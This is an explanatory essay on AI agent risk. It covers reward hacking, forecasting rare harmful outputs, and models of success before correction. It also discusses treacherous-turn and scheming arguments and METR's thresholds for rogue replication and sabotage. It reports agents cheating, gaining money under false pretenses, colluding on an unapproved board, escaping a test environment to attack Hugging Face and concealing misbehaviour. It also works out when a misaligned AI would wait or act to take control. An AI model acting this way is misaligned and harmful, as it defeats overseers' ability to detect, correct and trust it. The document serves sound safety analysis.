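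Cheating to finish a task can overlap with more dangerous behavior. Mythos 5 looked for money and set up accounts under false pretenses to finish a test exercise. Training an agent in ways that encourage cheating can also make it willing to do worse things. When Anthropic simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, none of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did in 38 percent of runs.

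Measured cheating rates can be too low as well. The UK's AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor misses some cases. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI also warns that cheating could do more damage as models improve, even if they cheat no more often. In the formula, the share of runs that attempt harm could stay level while the success rate and the damage per success rise.

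### Forecasting behavior too rare to see in a test

If one run in a million is dangerous, a test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate such rates from small samples. They measure how close each test question comes to producing the bad behavior, so they don't need to wait for it to appear.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the question's *elicitation probability*. If question i has elicitation probability p_i and the model answers each of n questions once, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is

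1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

This is the formula for repeated attempts, but with a different probability for each attempt. Most of the risk often comes from a few unusually dangerous questions, and a small test probably won't include the worst ones that users will eventually ask.

Extreme-value theory offers a way round this problem. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample grow regularly as the sample gets bigger. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

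When the probabilities are written as powers of ten, their exponents move closer to zero by the same factor each time the number of questions increases tenfold.

| Number of questions | Typical elicitation probability of the worst one | How known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−8 | Measured |
| 100 | 10^−4 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−2 (1%) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−1 (10%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−0.5 (32%) | Forecast |

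A developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that a set of 100,000 questions would probably include one that produces the dangerous answer about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings for this measure, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time. They underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

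They also applied their forecasting method to misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or move its own data elsewhere. When no instructions in the test sample had made the model prefer the bad action, they forecast how often instructions in a larger set would do so. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

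An error by a factor of 11 is good for an event nobody has yet observed, but in the table of invented numbers above it could be the difference between a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 67 percent chance. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale and assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does on a long task with real tools. The method forecasts only how often a model starts something harmful. To estimate how often it would finish, a developer would need a success curve for harmful plans, which nobody has measured.

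### One success or many?

The argument is strongest for harms where one success is enough. Releasing a deadly virus would be one example. Another might be an agent copying itself to computers its developers can't find, because the copy could then make further attempts out of their reach. Most harms agents have caused so far have not been of this kind.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about agents' behavior. An AI model sorted 3,607 of them by severity. About 79 percent described no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17 percent described a significant loss, and 3.4 percent described irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about serious failures than minor ones, so the true share of severe cases is probably lower. Even the break-ins at Anthropic did limited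 damage. The worst exposed several hundred rows of one company's data, and PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour.

Frequent harms tend to be small because they take fewer steps. Deleting a file takes one command, but a catastrophe that nobody can stop or repair would probably take a long plan, so agents would attempt it less often and succeed less often when they did. All three factors in the formula therefore have to refer to the same kind of act. Combining the frequency of minor misbehavior with the severity of a catastrophe gives an alarming number that doesn't measure the risk of either.

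Small harms can still add up, but an agent's unreliability affects them differently. The next table shows what happens if agents become ten times less successful, starting from 100 expected successes a year from independent attempts.

| Kind of harm | With 100 expected successes | With 10 expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| One success causes the disaster | Practically certain | 99.995% chance |
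| Each success adds the same damage | 100 units of damage | 10 units of damage |
| Disaster needs 50 successes in one year | Practically certain | Practically no chance |

Making the agents less capable does almost nothing at this scale to prevent a disaster that needs only one success. It reduces damage that accumulates, such as lost files or wasted money, in proportion to the drop in the agents' success rate. It can almost eliminate the danger of a disaster that needs many successes together. An attempt to paralyze a country's hospitals might be such a case, because disabling one would be a local emergency but disabling 50 in the same week could overwhelm the rest.

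When successes have to overlap in time, the speed of repair matters as much as the success rate. The average number of harms present at once equals the number arriving per year multiplied by how many years each one lasts, a rule known as Little's law. If agents break into ten networks a year and each break-in goes unnoticed for three months, two or three networks are compromised at a time, on average. To keep 50 compromised at once, the agents would need 200 break-ins a year. If companies found each break-in within a week, the agents would need 2,600 a year.

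If an agent disables a test and nobody notices, the resulting flaw can stay in a program for years, and flaws from thousands of sessions can pile up. They would make a lot of software easier for anyone to attack, but they wouldn't bring any particular agent closer to its goal. Small successes could add up to a deliberate catastrophe only if the agents in different sessions shared an aim and built on one another's work.

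### When attempts succeed or fail together

The formula for expected successes holds whether or not attempts are independent, as long as the average rates are right. Independence affects how the successes are spread. If many attempts share the same cause of failure, successes will occasionally come in large numbers at once, with long stretches of none in between.

Suppose 1,000 attempts each have a 0.1 percent chance of success, so the expected number of successes is always one.

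| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one success | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | Practically none |
| Ten groups of 100, each succeeding or failing as a whole | 1% | 1% |
| All succeed or fail together | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When copies of an agent tend to succeed or fail together, a thousand copies may amount to a single attempt. This weakens the argument that an agent that usually fails is still dangerous, if the harm needs only one success. But the argument is stronger for harms that need many successes together, because independent attempts would almost never produce them.

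Agents' attempts are far from independent, because runs of the same model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. All four Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's tests made the same mistake about the same company. Different models can behave very differently, as Gray Swan's cheating rates show, so the number of harmful attempts in a year may depend mostly on which model is popular.

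This also makes an average rate of harmful attempts hard to interpret. "One run in a million" could describe either a model that behaves badly once in every million runs, or a one-in-1,000 chance that the next popular model will behave badly once in every 1,000 runs. Over a billion runs, the first case would almost always produce about 1,000 attempts, while the second would usually produce none, with a one-in-1,000 chance of about a million. A good safety record from earlier models would provide little evidence about the second case.

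Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to get past models' safeguards, illustrate how unevenly successes can be distributed. The attackers were people, not agents, but they too could make many attempts with little effort and had a low success rate. They succeeded 157,308 times in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8 percent of the time. At that rate, someone who made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, would be virtually certain to succeed at least once. Yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 people did. Many may have sent just a few messages, and some were surely much more skilled than others.

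Agents that see one another's work can become still more alike. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, described in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions in a shared record. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated.

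The cheating carried over to new problems. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Vaid's agents were copying a way to pass a test, and a plan that takes weeks would be harder to copy. But one agent's discovery can raise both the number of attempts across a whole group and how often they succeed, so a success rate measured on agents working alone could be much too low.

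In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together on a cybersecurity test they were supposed to work on separately. According to Faisal, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the scoring program, and OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They did this to get a better score. Agents with a more dangerous aim could cooperate in the same way to combine many partial successes into one large one.

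## When would a misaligned agent need to be highly reliable?

A misaligned agent can rely on rare successes only if most of its failures have no consequences. If people notice a failed attempt to gain power, they will probably shut the agent down, retrain it or take away its access, and it may never get a second attempt.

A misaligned agent with a large plan might need money, then computers, then other people's cooperation, and a visible mistake at any stage could end the plan. Such an agent might have to be much more reliable than one doing ordinary work, where a supervisor can reject a bad result and ask again.

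### Success before correction

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability c, people catch the agent and end all further attempts. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed, with probability 1 − s − c, and the agent tries again. It then succeeds on the first attempt with probability s, on the second with probability (1 − s − c) × s, on the third with probability (1 − s − c)² × s, and so on. These add up to

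s / (1 − (1 − s − c)) = s / (s + c).

Suppose an agent can keep trying until it succeeds or is caught. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of failing and being caught, the agent eventually succeeds 9 percent of the time. If the chance of being caught is only 0.1 percent, it eventually succeeds 91 percent of the time, although it still fails 99 attempts in 100. Unnoticed failures only delay the outcome, so the odds of eventual success are the ratio of the chance of succeeding to the chance of being caught on each attempt.

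| Chance per attempt that people catch and stop the agent | Success rate per attempt for an even chance overall | Success rate per attempt for a 90% chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |

A dangerous agent needs to be highly reliable when people catch every failure. In that case, c equals 1 − s and the formula reduces to s. The agent effectively gets one attempt, so it needs a 90 percent success rate to have a 90 percent chance of succeeding.

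An agent needs to be more reliable when its plan has several stages. To have an even chance of completing ten stages, it needs a 93 percent chance of completing each one before people catch it, so its success rate per attempt has to be about 14 times the rate at which they catch it. That means it needs to succeed on 14 percent of attempts if people catch 1 percent, and on 70 percent if they catch 5 percent.

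The value of c depends on how often people notice a failure, how often they act on it, and how often the correction works. If people notice half of all attempts, act on half of those, and correct the problem 40 percent of the time when they act, c is 10 percent. Better detection alone could raise it to at most 20 percent.

Nobody knows c for a real developer, and that uncertainty affects the estimate. If c is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent, an agent with a 1 percent success rate has a 50 percent chance of eventual success. Putting the average of the two values into the formula would give only 17 percent. The model also treats s as fixed, so it overstates the chance of eventual success for an agent that keeps failing because it can't do the task at all.

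### When people stop only one run

The calculation changes if catching an agent ends only that run while other runs with the same goal continue. Each run has an s / (s + c) chance of success, or 9 percent in the first example. If the runs are independent, ten of them have a 61 percent chance of at least one success, and 50 have a 99 percent chance. To keep the risk at 9 percent, people would have to find what the runs have in common and correct all of them.

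They would also have to do it quickly. Suppose agents make d further attempts between the first one that people catch and the moment the correction takes effect. The agents fail overall only if people catch one before any succeeds and all d later attempts fail too, which has a probability of

c / (s + c) × (1 − s)^d.

If s is 1 percent and c is 10 percent, a delay of ten attempts raises the chance of success from 9 to 18 percent, and a delay of 100 attempts raises it to 67 percent. A model running in thousands of copies could make 100 attempts before engineers worked out what had happened in the first.

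### Would the agent choose to wait?

An agent that plans ahead might not attempt anything until its chances were good. Let q be its chance of success if it acts now, and let S, F and W be the values it puts on success, failure and waiting. Acting is worth qS + (1 − q)F on average, which is more than W only if

q > (W − F) / (S − F).

If success is worth 100 to the agent, failure 0 and waiting 60, it acts only when its chance of success is above 60 percent. If waiting is worth only 5, it acts even when that chance is 6 percent.

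A misaligned agent that needs high reliability to succeed could hide its goals until it is reliable enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A weak AI cooperates, more and more convincingly as it gets smarter, then turns on people without warning once it is strong enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the AI's reason for waiting, which is that revealing a misaligned goal while people could still modify it or shut it down would defeat its own purpose. If agents reason this way, they become dangerous only once they are reliable, but people get few failed attempts to learn from.

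*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines when a model would "scheme", meaning perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimated about a 25 percent chance of substantial scheming if developers use standard methods and long, varied tasks to train a somewhat better than human model that pursues goals and understands its situation. But he doubts that most goals would lead to scheming, because seeking power has drawbacks and may not work. He points out that plenty of people could use a billion dollars, but few try to start a billion-dollar company.

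Much depends on how ambitious the AI's goal is. An AI that wants to make at least one paperclip gains little by holding out for world domination. Carlsmith contrasts it with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and could make a dozen in training before people modified it. If a takeover would let it make 10^70, it might cooperate for even a very small chance of taking over later. In the formula, with W as the dozen it gives up and F as zero, any chance above about one in 10^69 would justify cooperating. But an AI this ambitious would wait only while it expected its odds to improve. If it expected nothing better later, it would act today even on a terrible chance.

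For waiting to make sense, the agent must also expect to keep its goal in the meantime. Suppose it will have a 90 percent chance of success later if its goal survives, and it counts losing its goal as a failure worth zero. If the goal has a 50 percent chance of surviving, waiting is worth 45 percent of S, so the agent should act now if its chance of success is above 45 percent. If the goal has only a 1 percent chance of surviving, that threshold falls to 0.9 percent. Carlsmith gives several reasons why an AI might expect its goal to have a low chance of surviving. Training may keep changing its goals even while it cooperates. The first model able to escape might come two generations later and want something else. An AI that cares only about the next six months also gains nothing by waiting a year for an opportunity.

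Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts the choice into a mathematical model. The AI earns a reward r at each step and multiplies the value of rewards by a factor γ for every step it has to wait for them. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p per step, so cooperation is worth

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If the AI takes control, it loses a one-time amount C and then collects its reward r forever, which is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. With γ at 0.99 and p at 1 percent, cooperation is worth about 50 rewards and control is worth 99 minus C. The AI therefore takes control if C is less than about 49 rewards.

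Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability q, failure means permanent shutdown, and C is zero, then the AI acts when q is greater than the value of cooperation divided by the value of control.

| Chance of shutdown per step while cooperating | Success rate above which the AI acts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

An AI that expects people to replace it soon, however well it behaves, has reason to act against them even if it will probably fail. If people shut down only AIs that misbehave, cooperation is safer for the AI, so it would need a higher chance of success before acting. A low threshold isn't obviously worse for people. An early attempt with a 9 percent chance of success will probably fail and reveal the problem, whereas a patient AI would wait until it was likely to win.

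Bostrom adds that shutdown may not deter an AI at all if it expects its developers to build a successor with a similar goal. Failure is then worth almost as much to the AI as waiting, so the threshold drops towards zero. This holds only if the failed attempt doesn't prompt the developers to give the successor a different goal.

### Agents that act on bad odds

The threshold applies to the agent's estimate of its chances, which could be badly wrong. In Li and colleagues' office tests, agents usually ended a failed attempt as if they had finished the job. An agent that can't tell when it has failed at an office task may also be bad at judging its odds of escaping from its developers.

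Even occasional misjudgment would matter across many runs. Suppose an agent gets one opportunity in each of 10,000 runs, each with a true 1 percent chance of success, and acts only if it thinks the chance is above 50 percent. If it overestimates the chance that badly in one run in 100, it will make about 100 attempts, with one expected success. Because the agent acts here only when it has misjudged its chances, the average attempt is far less likely to succeed than its threshold suggests. Whether any attempt succeeds depends again on how soon people catch one and correct the rest.

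Other agents may never make the comparison. The models that broke into real companies during Anthropic's 2026 tests, for example, were only trying to finish an exercise. Carlsmith notes that an AI that cares only about its reward for the current task might still try to escape to get it. For agents like these, s and c still describe the risk, but no threshold applies, and the agents may make attempts long before they are reliable.

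The possibility of a patient agent is therefore the main reason to expect danger only at high reliability. To be patient, an agent needs a goal that outlasts its current task, a fair idea of its own abilities, and some confidence that the goal will survive further training. Agents could meet one of these conditions without the others. For instance, a better memory for goals wouldn't make an agent a better judge of its chances.

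### What level of reliability worries METR?

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to say how capable an agent would have to be before two threats became realistic. METR regards both as precursors of an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise causes a rapid "intelligence explosion". The other is "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people.

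The model had a T50 of two hours and 42 minutes and a T80 of about half an hour. METR had earlier judged that modest further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either threat, and it wanted to know whether this still held for the next six months. It extended the trend for OpenAI's models, allowed for the company having equally strong models about two months before release, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a worst-case T50 of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most ways of projecting from its data would give an upper limit below 20 hours, which it judged too low for either threat.

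| Threat | Level METR considered too low | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI research more than ten times faster | T50 of up to 20 hours, with T80 about a quarter as long | People would still have to check too much of the work |
| Independent replication | The same | Opponents and messy conditions demand far more reliability |
| Sophisticated tampering with METR's own tests | T80 of no more than two hours | Agents are unreliable on longer tasks |

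METR said that agents below these thresholds were unlikely to be capable enough to be dangerous, but it did not give a horizon at which agents would be capable enough.

Research can't go more than 1/v times faster if people spend a fraction v of the original working time reviewing and correcting what an agent does. METR thought that reviewing an agent's code would take more than 10 percent of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that need hardly any supervision. It also noted that its early-2025 study found little or no gain for experienced programmers, even though agents at the time had a T50 of about an hour.

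But research can accelerate a good deal before it accelerates tenfold. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked how substantially research could accelerate before full automation. METR also thought that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. By November, a METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. This doubling can't be compared directly with METR's tenfold level, which refers to an individual researcher's speed. The study does suggest that agents can speed up research while people still catch and reject many of their failures.

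This kind of reliability also has little to do with whether a harmful plan works. METR worries about faster research because it could create or worsen other risks, even if the agents doing the research have no misaligned goals.

An agent that replicated independently would be carrying out its own plan, and METR expected this to require much more reliability. The agent would have to run complex operations while police and fraud investigators looked for it. METR pointed out that agents able to solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

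By early 2026, METR had begun to distinguish between starting such an operation and keeping it going. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

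In a standard model of population growth, each rogue copy makes new copies at one constant rate and people remove copies at another. If copying is no faster than removal, a population that starts from one copy is certain to die out. If copying is twice as fast as removal, the population has a 50 percent chance of lasting. An agent could therefore often succeed at copying itself without posing a lasting threat, and a fairly small improvement could change that.

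The required level of reliability is least definite for sabotage. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max left out general sabotage of an AI developer and considered only whether the model had tampered with METR's tests or deliberately done badly on them. METR thought sophisticated tampering was unlikely, partly because the model probably had a T80 of less than two hours. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's standard for sabotage is whether a model poses a significant risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, with no success rate specified.

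T80, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, is worth looking at for sabotage, where an agent might need many small successes. If the agent keeps going until people catch it, it succeeds s/c times on average, where s is its chance of succeeding on each attempt and c is its chance of being caught on each attempt. If people catch every failure and no successes, an agent with a 50 percent success rate averages one act of sabotage, one with an 80 percent rate averages four, and one with a 99 percent rate averages 99. If people miss most failures, a much less reliable agent could do as much damage.

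### Why METR no longer relies on horizons alone

The best models now have a T50 of roughly a working week on METR's tasks, about twice METR's 20-hour ceiling. They have already passed the level that METR called too low to be dangerous, but METR never said how far above it the danger would start.

The measurements have also become less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored the model's cheating.

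| Treatment of cheating | T50 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't regard any of these as a sound measurement. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting this as a failure makes sense if the horizon is meant to measure ability to do the work. But an agent with a harmful goal would have no reason to stick to permitted methods. The 270-hour figure still doesn't measure danger, because a trick that fools a test's scoring program may be useless outside the test.

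METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It still thought current models' lack of capability limited the risk of catastrophic loss of control more than their alignment did, but it expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* sets out what METR now proposes to study at each developer: past incidents, whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. None of this requires a particular horizon. Assessing whether agents could do serious harm without being caught comes close to estimating s and c together, and a horizon measures only success.

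### Have failures led to correction?

The argument that a misaligned agent would need to be highly reliable depends on people fixing the problems that a failed attempt reveals. Public evidence shows that people often notice misbehavior in tests, but there is much less evidence on whether they remove the cause.

Cheating on METR's tests is one example. METR's reviewers confirmed 14 cheating runs out of 385 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, or about 4 percent. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. The wording of instructions can affect these rates, so the underlying tendency to cheat may not have grown. But detecting cheating in one model hadn't eliminated it from a later one. Developers might respond more firmly to an escape attempt than to cheating on a test, but there is little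 evidence yet either way.

METR nevertheless found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and that OpenAI detected incidents in its internal use and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It partly credited OpenAI for not training the model to make its written reasoning look better, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

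It also warned that it might become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less. Training might have removed the tendency, or the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought the second explanation was plausible partly because the incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to conceal misbehavior. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's later test could therefore be very good news, or it could be weak evidence about the model's goals. The tests differ too much to show how far OpenAI's models have changed since June.

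Bostrom anticipated a related mistake. He imagined a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill innocent people because their AI makes errors of judgment. Engineers build smarter systems, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that a smarter AI is a safer one. That is true of accidents caused by incompetence, but it doesn't follow that greater intelligence makes an AI safer when it has a harmful goal and is waiting for a better chance to act on it.

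Correction can still reduce the risk, even if the cases it leaves are harder to find. Suppose that, of 100 models, ten would act on a harmful goal at the first opportunity, one has such a goal but would wait, and 89 have no such goal. If developers detect and withdraw all ten that act early, the share with a harmful goal falls from 11 percent to about 1 percent, but the one that remains gives no warning.

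Outsiders can't easily check how well correction works. OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. Companies had no right to approve the text of the Frontier Risk Report, but they could leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

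To measure correction, an evaluator would have to know what a developer changed after each incident and whether the behavior came back in situations the new training hadn't covered. METR says ordinary pre-release tests can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to a company's internal systems.
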